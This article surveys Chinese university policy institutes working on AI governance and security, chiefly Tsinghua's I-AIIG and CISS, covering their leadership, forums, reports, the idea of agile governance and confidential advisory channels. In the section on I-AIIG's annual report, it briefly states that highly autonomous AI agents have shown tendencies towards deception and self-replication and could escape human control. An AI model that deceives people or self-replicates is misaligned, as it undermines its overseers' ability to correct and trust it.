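# Chinese university institutes for AI governance and international security

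## University policy institutes in China and which of them work on AI

Several Chinese universities run policy institutes that study how artificial intelligence should be governed and how it affects international security. The best known are the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), both at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Peking University and Shanghai's Fudan and Tongji universities have similar institutes. Their scholars publish, advise officials and meet foreign experts. Outsiders pay attention to them partly because open discussion with Chinese officials has become rarer, a trend described in *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a study of Chinese think tanks by the German research institute MERICS.

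### What a university think tank is

China has more than 1,900 think tanks, and MERICS sorts them by their distance from the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. "Official" think tanks are units of a party or government body, and party secretaries with bureaucratic rank lead them. "Semi-official" think tanks belong to a public organisation. They include university think tanks, which are policy research institutes inside a university and subject to its party committee. "Civil" think tanks register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, have no public payroll and have the least direct effect on policy.

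The party committee at Renmin University in Beijing supervises the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies. MERICS judges that this supervision probably has little effect on the institute's daily management or choice of topics. The committee can still veto an activity or start disciplinary proceedings.

Published staff lists suggest that universities fill the top posts from their own ranks. A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's party committee heads the management committee of CISS, and the centre's director, Da Wei, is a Tsinghua professor of international relations. Fudan went further by having its president, Jin Li, lead its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), with a vice president, Chen Zhimin, as executive director, according to the university's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025).

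If Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS, PKU, not the better-known London institute with the same initials) is typical, money comes largely from the state, project by project. Its review of 2025 lists eleven new projects. The National Social Science Fund, a state research fund, supported two. A bureau of the Central National Security Commission commissioned two more, and that commission's Beijing counterpart, the foreign ministry, the commerce ministry and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences commissioned one each. A private foundation paid for one, and the last two were internal. Party or state bodies therefore backed eight of the eleven projects, though this count doesn't show their share of the funding. Private money plays a part elsewhere, as at the Chongyang Institute, which was started with a grant from an investment company.

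The foreign ministry also designates some institutes as "key cooperative" institutions for its policy research. Peking University's institute and its predecessor have held this title six consecutive times since 2009. Fudan University's international studies institute also holds it for 2025–2027, according to the banner on its staff page *CAI Cuihong* (2022).

Four other kinds of organisation turn up constantly in the same conversations, and it is easy to take them for university institutes.

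The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests AI systems as well as writing about them. According to *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), it began trustworthiness evaluations in about 2019 or 2020 and evaluations of large language models in 2023.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence agency, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing. Outwardly, CICIR resembles other foreign-policy institutes, with a journal and an American studies department. Chinese media rarely acknowledge its tie to the ministry, according to a US government profile publicized in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood,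 2011).

Academies of social sciences are more like universities. The national academy, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. MERICS likens it to an entire university and says it has more room for political topics than most organisations. Local academies, such as the one in Shanghai, mainly serve local party committees and governments.

Technical laboratories do research on AI itself. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* compares Chinese institutions with the American and British AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate AI models. It lists I-AIIG only under international cooperation, while the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab appears there and also under technical research and evaluations. A university policy institute can recommend how to test a dangerous model, but another organization has to run the test.

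### The drive for "new-type think tanks"

A campaign to build think tanks, which began around 2013, did much to shape the present landscape. Xi Jinping called building "think tanks with Chinese characteristics" a major and urgent task in 2014, and in January 2015 the Party and the State Council issued instructions for it, available in English as DigiChina's *CCP General Office and State Council General Office Opinions* (2015). The first principle was that the Party manages think tanks. The goal for 2020 was an ordered system covering ministries, academies, universities, the army and companies, with 50 to 100 "high-end" think tanks at the top. By MERICS's count, 29 have received that status, all of them official think tanks, public universities or institutes belonging to them.

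A body had to meet eight standards to qualify as a new-type think tank. It needed full-time researchers and a recognised expert, sustainable funding, a long-term field of policy research, a charter, systems for gathering information and channels for passing on its results. It also had to obey the law and be able to cooperate internationally. The instructions also required universities to produce think tanks that the Party and governments "trust and use".

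The system most plainly rewards usefulness to officials. Evaluations are supposed to combine the opinions of users, academic peers and society, and the main users are the government departments that request the work. Departments may buy reports by tender or commission them directly, and think-tank experts may hold concurrent posts in party and government offices. The system also rewards activity abroad. The instructions encourage partnerships with well-known foreign think tanks, overseas offices, simpler approval for exchanges and the placing of Chinese experts in international organisations. These measures are meant to raise the country's "international discourse power", its ability to set the terms of debate. Think tanks are also supposed to explain party theory and policy to the Chinese public.

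The same text requires permission to make public any research that a party committee or government has commissioned, or that touches on national security. It also calls for "research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline", which amounts to wide freedom of inquiry and much less freedom to publish. This makes the institutes very hard to judge from outside, because the papers that officials commissioned are the least likely to be on their websites. Universities also faced more general pressure. A day before the think-tank instructions came out, the authorities announced a document on propaganda and ideology in higher education. DigiChina's *Opinions Concerning Further Strengthening and Improving Propaganda and Ideology Work* (2015) places it in a series meant to tighten political discipline in academia.

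Institutes describe their work in the campaign's language. Peking University's institute presents its annual North Pavilion Dialogue, a gathering of former ministers and scholars, as part of carrying out Xi's directive on new-type think tanks. CISS, I-AIIG and CGAIG were all founded after 2015, and their stated aims closely fit the instructions. This does not prove that the campaign led to their creation, since policy institutes everywhere were taking up AI in those years.

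### The main institutes

The table lists the institutions that matter most for AI and international security. The last, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), is a government think tank and not part of a university, but its scholars belong to the same professional community.

| Body | University | Founded | Leading figures | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Tsinghua | 2020 | Xue Lan (head); Andrew Yao (chair of the academic committee) | Global governance of AI |
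| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Tsinghua | 2018 | Da Wei (director); Xiao Qian, Chen Qi and Liu Feng (deputy directors) | International security, US–China relations, military AI |
| Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS), attached to the School of International Studies | Peking | 2013; predecessor 2007 | Wang Jisi (founding president); Yu Tiejun (president) | International strategy, US–China relations |
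| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), with its secretariat at the Fudan Development Institute | Fudan | 2025 | Jin Li (director); Chen Zhimin (executive director); Cai Cuihong (deputy director) | AI governance, with stress on developing countries |
| Research Base for International Governance in Cyberspace; Institute of China's Strategic Studies | Tongji | Both active by 2024 | Men Honghua and Lu Chuanying (director and deputy director of the cyberspace base) | Cyberspace governance, AI, Chinese strategy |
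| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) | None | 1960 | Chen Dongxiao (president); Yang Jiemian (chairman of the academic advisory council) | Chinese foreign policy, including cyberspace |

Only two of these institutes, I-AIIG and CGAIG, work exclusively on AI. I-AIIG pairs Xue, a science policy scholar, with Yao, a computer scientist who holds the Turing Award, his field's highest prize. CGAIG opened at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 with support from the city government. It promises training and policy dialogue for countries of the Global South. Most of its people hold another post at Fudan. Asia Experts Forum's *AI and New Geopolitics* identifies Cai as a professor at the Center for American Studies. European Leadership Network's *Tianjiao Jiang* lists Jiang, a specialist in emerging technology and security, at both the Development Institute and CGAIG.

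At other institutes, AI is one topic among many. Peking University's institute held seven sessions of its North Pavilion Salon in 2025, and three listed AI among their topics, twice as a field of US–China competition and once in a discussion of nuclear strategy and deterrence. At SIIS, AI is handled by a cyberspace centre run jointly with the Party's central cyberspace commission. SIIS's *Center for International Cyberspace Governance* dates the centre to 2018 and includes AI security and governance in its remit.

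CISS held a Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security on 14 January 2026, and the guest list suggests how few people are involved. According to CISS (2026), nearly 30 people attended, from Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Tongji universities, the army's National Defense University, CICIR and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Someone from CISS chaired each of the four sessions, which covered trends in security governance, the military use of AI, its misuse by terrorists and criminals, and international rules. CGAIG then posted CISS's account of the forum on its own site (CGAIG 2026). CISS's list of institutions at its seminar on military AI that July again included Tsinghua, CICIR and Tongji, along with the army's Academy of Military Sciences and the UN's disarmament research institute (CISS 2026).

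Hosts tend to invite people they know, but people's careers also show close ties between the institutes. Xiao Qian, who chaired the first session in January, is deputy director of CISS and vice dean of I-AIIG, and also runs Tsinghua's international office. CISS's committees include Xue Lan of I-AIIG, Wang Jisi of Peking University and Huang Renwei of Fudan. Da Wei spent more than two decades at CICIR before he moved to universities, according to CISS's *DA Wei*. Lu Chuanying is a professor at Tongji, a non-resident fellow at CISS and a former senior fellow at SIIS, as CISS's *LU Chuanying* also shows. In 2026 he spoke on US–China competition at Fudan's Shanghai Forum. Because of these ties, agreement between a Tsinghua paper and a Tongji paper is weaker evidence of a broad Chinese consensus, since their authors may well have attended the same seminars shortly before writing.

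Fifteen organisations put their names to the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), including Fudan, Tongji, CICIR, CAICT and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Tsinghua and Peking University did not, so the institutes do not form a single group.

### Dialogue tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and track 2 talks involve private experts only. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, people speak more freely in unofficial talks, new ideas can reach negotiators through them, and they keep a channel open when official relations are bad. China and the United States have held all three kinds of talks on AI. In May 2024 officials met in Geneva for their first bilateral talks on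 AI while a track 2 group was meeting in Thailand, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported. In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI for the first time within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A month earlier Beijing had hosted a track 1.5 meeting with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). University scholars are best suited to track 2, where CISS has a long-running dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington. The Chinese participants are "private" only in a loose sense, since the professors work for public universities under party committees.

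### Anquan: safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and it is not always obvious which a translator should use. In 2025 China issued a national standard for generative AI services, with Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities among the drafting organisations. The drafters' own English title uses "security". CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), mostly uses "safety", because its translators judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville concludes that the same standard puts political security first, because its list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Decoding China's *Security* likewise defines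 state security (*guojia anquan*) as the protection of the Party's rule against threats at home and abroad. Colville was arguing against Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who holds that *anquan* in Chinese AI policy has begun to cover the dangers that worry foreign researchers, including risks to human survival. The two readings are partly compatible, and Colville grants that some of the 31 risks match international standards. Readers therefore have to tell from the details whether a Chinese paper on "AI *anquan*" is about a model that escapes human control, a model that criticises the Party, or both.

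## Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance

Tsinghua University approved I-AIIG in April 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT drew many others into AI policy. I-AIIG says it aims to study the theory and policy needs of global AI governance, raise Tsinghua's influence in the world, and provide "intellectual support" for China's part in that governance. The institute is open about working for a national cause, so its work will probably include some advocacy along with the scholarship.

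The dean, Xue Lan, has two vice deans, Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian. Liang often explains Chinese AI policy to journalists. Xiao also holds a post at CISS and so links the institute to Tsinghua's security scholars. In April 2026, Xiao hosted the CISS podcast episode *Global South, Middle Powers, and the Emerging Order of AI Governance* with the I-AIIG researcher Wang Jingyu. They discussed whether developing countries and middle powers now shape AI rules or merely join an agenda that others have set.

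Andrew Yao chairs the academic committee, which gives the policy institute some standing among computer scientists. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), he also leads Tsinghua's College of AI and the institute behind the "Yao Class", an undergraduate programme that supplies talent to many of China's leading AI start-ups.

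I-AIIG's foreign partners include the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. It also works with the UN Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. Its closest international tie seems to be with United Nations University, the UN's research arm. The two have signed a memorandum of understanding, and Tsinghua and the UN university's Macau institute have opened a joint hub, which I-AIIG describes as one of the first of its kind in mainland China.

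### Xue Lan's route to AI

Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon, according to *Agile Governance*, an interview by the podcast host Kaiser Kuo recorded in June 2026. From 2000 to 2018 he helped lead Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, rising from associate dean to dean. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China. He sits on the UN's Committee of Experts on Public Administration, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council.

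He previously worked on science policy, which studies how a state promotes and steers new technology, and crisis management, which studies how officials act before they know all the facts. AI raises both problems at once. One of the institute's early publications, a 2021 report on the use of AI against Covid-19 in China, combined the two subjects.

China's 2017 national AI plan also created a role for someone like Xue, because it called for attention to risks and for a system of governance. Many technical experts were slower to take an interest. In a speech on 1 April 2024, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), Xue recalled that in 2020 some of them thought it too early to discuss governance. He said that people also worried less then about AI systems as capable as humans, and that ChatGPT changed attitudes. He has since signed international warnings about extreme risks.

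Xue Lan's training in science policy still shows in how he argues. In a July 2026 speech, published in English as *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he compared today's large language models to the engines of the first cars. For a decade or two after Karl Benz's prototype, the car was a toy for the rich. It became ordinary transport only after Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300 and governments built roads. Petrol stations, car loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights followed. After the Second World War, cars reshaped cities and the demand for oil changed international politics.

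Xue concluded that AI needs three kinds of support: computing and energy, institutions such as liability rules and safety audits, and organisations and a public able to use the technology well. He gave the example of self-driving lorries. Officials at the California Public Utilities Commission had told his research group that the technology was ready for long-haul routes, but they expected slow adoption because drivers' unions opposed it. On this view, rules can enable a technology as well as slow it down, as traffic law made mass driving possible while restraining drivers.

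### The forum and other regular work

The institute's main event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. It has issued an outcome report on the forum for every year from 2021 to 2025. The 2025 meeting took place at the University of Melbourne under the theme "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?" The National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology co-hosted it, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025). I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) lists the rector of United Nations University and the UN's road safety envoy among the opening speakers.

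Foreign partners played a substantial part in the Melbourne programme. The ethics organisation Globethics chaired the panel on collective action for AI safety, according to its report *Global experts map path forward for AI safety in Melbourne* (2025), which lists the University of Melbourne as the host and Tsinghua as a collaborator. Working with foreign partners in this way has an obvious advantage for a Chinese institute, since people who might turn down an invitation to a Chinese government event can attend a university conference in Australia.

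The institute also holds a forum at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai and runs side events at UN meetings. More than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society attended the July 2026 forum, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026).

Besides holding conferences, the institute publishes a newsletter on international AI governance and runs lecture and dialogue series. In a youth bootcamp supported by the UN Development Programme, student teams apply AI to the UN's development goals, and 14 teams reached one online final. A newer youth competition runs through United Nations University's AI network.

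Some of the research has little to do with diplomacy. In one paper featured on I-AIIG's home page, researchers found that citizens contacted the government less when it answered them with automated systems, and that systems that learn from data reduced contact more than systems that follow fixed rules. This work belongs to public administration, the field in which Xue made his career.

### Two reports on measurement and infrastructure

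In Melbourne the institute issued its annual overview, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025). The ten-page report surveys the year's technology and policy without original data or interviews. Its first part pairs technical trends with governance problems. People could lose control of AI agents that plan and act alone, because highly autonomous systems have shown tendencies towards deception and self-replication. Robots and self-driving cars raise the question of who is responsible for harm. Open-source models spread the technology and make misuse easier.

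The institute then reviews how governments, international bodies, scientists and companies have responded to these problems. It sees "superficial prosperity", with many summits and declarations that have had little effect. It argues that multilateral agendas are fragmented, that most results are statements of principle, and that the steady flow of non-binding texts creates an illusion of action.

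It offers four reasons for the gap. Regulators want stable knowledge, but AI keeps changing. Policymakers treat development and governance as opposites, so they leave safety for later. States that see AI as a strategic asset loosen rules at home and build alliances abroad. Finally, there is no common benchmark for turning broad principles into standards that can be checked.

The recommendations are for governments to use regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under supervision in real conditions, and to build safety requirements into technical standards early. Rival powers should hold regular talks on shared interests such as AI safety and alignment (making systems act as people intend). Companies should turn voluntary pledges into commitments that outsiders can audit.

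The report takes its title from its fourth recommendation, in which the institute calls for a quantitative framework for comparing how countries govern AI. Such an index would show, for example, that a country had strong technology but weak regulation. It would also draw money towards neglected work and help countries recognise one another's standards.

This aim is sensible, but the proposal doesn't specify the indicators, weights, data sources or who would do the scoring, which are the difficult parts of designing an index. An index that counted laws and initiatives would give high scores to the busy, ineffective governance that the institute criticizes. Measuring whether dangerous models are caught before release would be far more useful, but also far harder, because it would require test results that companies and governments often keep private.

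The institute also treats countries unevenly. It describes China as combining development with governance and helping to close the global AI divide, and the United States and the European Union as turning towards deregulation. It links American policy to a drive for technological dominance but makes no comparable criticism of Chinese policy. It observes that voluntary initiatives by the technology community have not produced enforceable limits, yet it presents a voluntary safety commitment that Chinese companies signed in July 2025 as a step from principle to practice.

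It is more candid about international bodies that Beijing supports. It notes that the UN's new scientific panel and governance dialogue are largely advisory and will have limited influence without enforcement powers. Groupings led by developing countries, such as BRICS and the African Union, are short of money and infrastructure.

That shortage is the background to a second I-AIIG report from the same month, *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure* (2025). The report is about infrastructure that countries build and share so that more of them benefit from AI. The annual overview gives much of the reasoning. High-quality computing power is scarce and increasingly clustered along geopolitical lines, and data centres strain electricity grids. A poor country can therefore have access to a free open-source model but lack the machines to run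 it widely. Sharing also raises a political problem, because the owner of a shared data centre could cut off its users.

### Agile governance

The idea most closely associated with Xue is agile governance, which means making provisional rules quickly and revising them as a technology changes. The term was already in international use when the World Economic Forum published its white paper *Agile Governance* (2018). Xue has since described it in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, as an approach that China advocates. The term has thus entered Chinese policy and is now presented abroad as a Chinese contribution.

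In the interview with Kuo, Xue said that officials normally collect evidence, try to close every gap, and consult experts and affected groups before issuing a rule. By the time they finish, AI has changed. Xue therefore argued that regulators have to change their mindset and accept incomplete rules.

They also have to stop treating companies as opponents in a game of cat and mouse. In a 2024 speech that Geopolitechs also translated, Xue had explained that companies may not know what worries the government, and officials may not know what risks a new system carries. The last element is a preference for light-touch tools over heavy penalties.

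The Chinese government issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, rather than waiting for a comprehensive AI law. Officials published a strict draft of the generative AI rules, then softened it within months. The final version, which is provisional and titled "Interim Measures", called for equal emphasis on development and safety.

This sequence fits Xue's idea well but is weak evidence that the idea caused it. Singer and colleagues link the softer final version to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the Covid-19 lockdowns. A government with that motive might have done the same without any theory of agility.

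A more basic objection is that a state that can loosen rules quickly can tighten them just as quickly, which companies may find hard to plan around. Kuo suggested that China's 2021 crackdown on its technology companies might have been a failure of the model, or perhaps a different kind of agility. Xue seems aware of the difficulty, since in 2024 he asked for governance that was predictable as well as agile. Those two goals are in tension, and a company deciding whether to make a ten-year investment will probably care more about predictability.

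Bureaucracies are also poorly suited to agile governance. *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese paper from 2024, observes that there is now a consensus in favour of agility, but regulators still lack guidance on how to achieve it. It proposes sorting AI applications by the features of each industry and matching each class to a set of policy tools. This would make agile governance more predictable but somewhat slower, because somebody has to keep the classes up to date. Scholars elsewhere now use the concept to analyse the whole Chinese system, as Junhua Zhu does in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance* (2026).

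### The regime complex

Agile governance is mainly about rules within a country. For international governance, Xue uses the idea of a regime complex, a political science term for a set of institutions that overlap on one issue, with none in charge of the others. In 2024 he said that the UN may look like the highest authority but cannot manage companies, and that the Chinese government can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones.

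Scientific advice on AI risk is one example of such overlap. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, nearly 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the International AI Safety Report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel. The report and the panel are both meant to inform governments about the evidence, but they are independent of each other. If their conclusions about a danger differed, each government could cite the one it preferred.

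Xue made the argument to a Chinese audience in a joint interview on the theory page of *People's Daily*. An English version appears in Tracking People's Daily as *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. He said the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and individual governments all write standards that overlap and sometimes conflict. Countries face a "maze of rules" that is costly to follow and less effective than it should be.

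Chinese and Western writers had already applied the concept of a regime complex to AI. *Weaving a global network of AI governance* (2023), from a Chinese AI ethics institute, described the existing bodies as a regime complex and proposed a new UN agency to join them into a network. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several institutions would emerge rather than a single solution.

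The Carnegie paper presents this outcome as inelegant but likely. Xue stresses its drawbacks and wants the UN to be the main channel, with other bilateral and multilateral talks around it. That is also Beijing's official position, and it suits China, which is outside the OECD and the G7. Xue may still be right about the drawbacks, but his remedy is weaker because his own institute acknowledges that the new UN bodies cannot compel anyone. Giving the UN the central role would make the system easier to understand, but it would not make any of the rules binding.

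### Strengths and limits

The institute is best at convening people. It can bring together UN officials, foreign academics and Chinese policy scholars, and it co-hosted the Paris event where CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, made its debut. It is harder to establish whether these meetings change anything. Attendance figures measure only reach, and the institute's complaint about gatherings that end in general principles could apply to some of its own forums.

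The institute is also good at explaining one political system to another. Three days after Premier Li Qiang announced an AI cooperation initiative in New York in September 2025, Liang explained its significance in China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025). Before the 2026 World AI Conference, Xiao wrote a similar article, *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), for the state broadcaster CGTN. The institute also brings foreign ideas into China. Its website carries warnings about uncontrolled AI from the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Xue, who spoke about AI risk at the US Capitol in April 2026, regularly describes American and European policy to Chinese audiences.

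The institute leaves the testing of AI models to others and has no legal authority. Its scholars can recommend a sandbox or an audit, but a ministry has to create the sandbox or require the audit.

Published dissent is a sensitive matter, but Xue has bluntly criticised China's progress in AI, a national priority. In the April 2024 speech he said that many of China's more than 130 large language models were shells built around foreign open-source systems. He complained that data was poor and that investors were short-sighted, partly because they worried about unstable capital-market policy. He also argued that China's innovation system still followed a linear path from laboratory to product, and that the gap with the United States had widened.

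These criticisms, however, concerned how well China was pursuing its goals. The institute's main publications do not criticise the goals themselves, the Party's control of information or China's positions abroad in the same way. Xue has also come close to the official line at times. In August 2026 he published *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* on the theory page of *People's Daily*, with a co-author from a research centre devoted to Xi Jinping's political thought. An article published there is good evidence of what the Party is willing to print, but much weaker evidence of what Xue would advise in private.

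## How academic advice reaches the party and government

Scholars in China can advise officials in at least six ways. They sit on expert committees, serve as counsellors to the State Council, do research for ministries, write confidential reports, lecture to the Politburo (the party's senior leadership body) and publish signed articles in party media. Only the articles are fully public. For the rest, outsiders rely on interviews, official summaries and the institutes' own descriptions.

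### Which bodies handle AI

Ministries and similar agencies write nearly all of China's AI regulations, while party commissions above them give political direction and approval. The table's account of each body's role comes from Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI*, which mapped this system for American readers in 2026. The last column is mostly an inference from those roles, because ministries rarely publish what they ask of academics.

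| Body | Role in AI policy | Likely use for scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding rules; runs the registration and testing of models | Comments on draft rules, help with technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy among ministries; leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy | Studies of growth, computing power and the cost of regulation |
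| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on scientific strategy; funds major projects | Forecasts, ethical principles |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses, industry standards and technical tests | Technical evaluation, much of it from its own institutes such as CAICT |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Conducts AI diplomacy, coordinated by its arms control department | Research on foreign positions, unofficial dialogues |
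| Ministry of Finance | Has little direct part, though a vice minister reportedly helped set up AI talks with the United States | Research on economic relations |

The CAC also serves as the office of a party commission that Xi used to chair, which gives it close access to the top leadership. For years it focused mainly on political content, but over the past two years it and the bodies under it have taken up other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. Scholars who study those dangers are therefore more likely to find an audience there than they were in 2021.

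Influence has also moved between ministries. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the science ministry led after the national AI plan of 2017, and how the CAC overtook it during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020. The NDRC gained influence after the release of ChatGPT, when leaders were worried about growth. Leaders never announced its coordinating role, but one sign of it is that the NDRC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. A scholar's good connection to one ministry can therefore lose much of its value within a few years.

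In foreign policy, the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission coordinates the whole system, and according to MERICS its instructions reach think tanks too.

### Expert committees and counsellors

Xue Lan chairs the national AI governance committee, which advises the science ministry. Its members include Zeng Yi, a researcher on AI and ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2021 the committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which call for ensuring that AI always remains under human control. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and Singer and colleagues treat this document as the first significant appearance of those worries in Chinese policy.

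The norms are "soft law", or principles without binding force. They had an effect mainly because later documents reused them. Sheehan finds that principles from the ministry's expert committees continued to influence the wording of later documents, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can link named academics to an official text and then trace its language into another.

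The committee's position has probably weakened since then, because it is attached to the science ministry, which has concentrated on strategy and been less involved in domestic rules since a reorganisation in 2023. The ministry led an early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry took the lead when the reviews became a formal regulation in 2025.

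Members of the State Council's Counsellors' Office, founded in 1949, advise as individuals and can send suggestions straight to senior officials. Wang Huiyao, who founded the private Center for China and Globalization, has been a counsellor. The Party keeps its own list of "directly managed experts". Yi Gang joined the list in 2005, when he was a senior official at the central bank, and later became the bank's governor. In *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, Wang Shaoguang considers the people on this list much more influential than ordinary advisers. He is an emeritus professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and has himself written for the leadership.

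Xue advises the State Council too, but what he has told it about AI is not public.

### Research for ministries

CISS does research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance, according to a description of its AI project in its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The description gives no titles, dates or budgets for this research. It establishes that the ministries are customers, but not that the research changed anything they did. The finance ministry is a surprising customer because it has little to do with AI. Its interest may come from its part in economic talks with Washington, but CISS does not explain it.

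Many requests from officials are probably routine. MERICS cites a study on urban transport, material for a speech and background notes for a meeting with foreigners. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua, used to explain to the leadership what major United Nations and World Bank reports said and what they meant for China. Scholars at I-AIIG and CISS are well placed to do the same for foreign AI policy, since they follow it closely and know many of the people who make it.

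CISS also wants officials more involved in its unofficial dialogues. After four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, CISS and its Swiss partner, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, recommended inviting people from defence, foreign policy and governance institutions as observers. They expected this to make the discussions more useful for policy, but it might also make participants more careful about what they say.

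### From a scholar's draft to a leader's comment

Internal reference reports (*neican*) are short, confidential policy memos. In *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, Zhao (2022) used interviews with six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators to reconstruct how these memos reach the party and government. None of Zhao's examples is about AI, though one government office worked with researchers in fields from chemistry to international relations.

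The process often begins when an official in a local party office, a ministry or the state news agency Xinhua asks a leading researcher for a report. Many academics had never heard of the system before the early 2010s. One scholar recalled that in 2013 a ministry asked her to turn a book into a 3,000-word report. She was busy and told the officials to do it themselves, not realising that they wanted a *neican*.

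The scholar writes a report of up to about 6,000 words that describes a problem, proposes a solution and names the people or departments that should act. It needs no literature review or theory, and much less evidence than a journal article.

Editors in the receiving office then judge the draft. In Shenzhen, where anyone may submit a report, they score it against secret criteria, somewhat as an academic journal would. Successful reports can go on to the Party's General Office in Beijing, which receives material every day from provincial offices, Xinhua and selected institutions that can submit directly. Its staff choose reports and edit them into classified journals for the leaders.

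A leader interested in the report may write a *pishi*, or comment, on it. Officials then have to carry out any instructions in the comment. One official told Zhao that tens of thousands of reports reach the General Office each year and the "core leader", meaning Xi, comments on only a few hundred.

The wording of a leader's comment on a report strongly affects how the government responds. One scholar in the study received two comments. In the first, the leader named an official who should see the report and a department that should deal with the problem, and ministries quickly began an investigation. In the second, the leader only asked the relevant departments to study the report, and little happened.

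Confidentiality lets scholars criticise more freely than they could in print. Zhao found that an author who displeases a leader is unlikely to suffer anything worse than receiving no more comments from that leader. Local officials may still discourage a scholar from reporting the officials' failures to Beijing. Publishing openly can be riskier. Peking University's institute withdrew a public report on technological competition with the United States.

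Some confidential advice has had very large effects. In March 1986 four scientists wrote to the leadership to propose that China develop strategic high technology. Deng Xiaoping commented that the matter needed a swift decision. Over the next six months, more than 200 experts worked out the plan for the 863 Program, which funded Chinese high technology for decades.

Wang Shaoguang includes this letter among his six cases of successful advice. Another is a 1993 report on the capacity of the Chinese state, which Xinhua circulated internally before the fiscal and tax reforms of that period. Wang counts six of its seven recommendations as adopted, but he wrote the report himself, with Hu Angang. Because he chose only successes, his cases are good evidence that the channel can work but not of how often it does.

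### Why universities count the comments

A leader's comment benefits almost everyone who handled the report. The General Office ranks local party offices by the information they supply, and a low ranking can damage a local leader's career. Local leaders pass this pressure on to their departments. In the city of Yinchuan, each department had to submit at least 20 items a month. An item earned 5 points if the city's information office accepted it, 25 if the General Office in Beijing did, and 30 if a central leader commented on it.

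Heads of public universities hold posts in the same official hierarchy, and their superiors consider leaders' comments when appraising them. After 2014, the head of one university under the Ministry of Education began listing the number of internal reports in the annual report to the ministry. University managers therefore have good reason to reward staff who write such reports.

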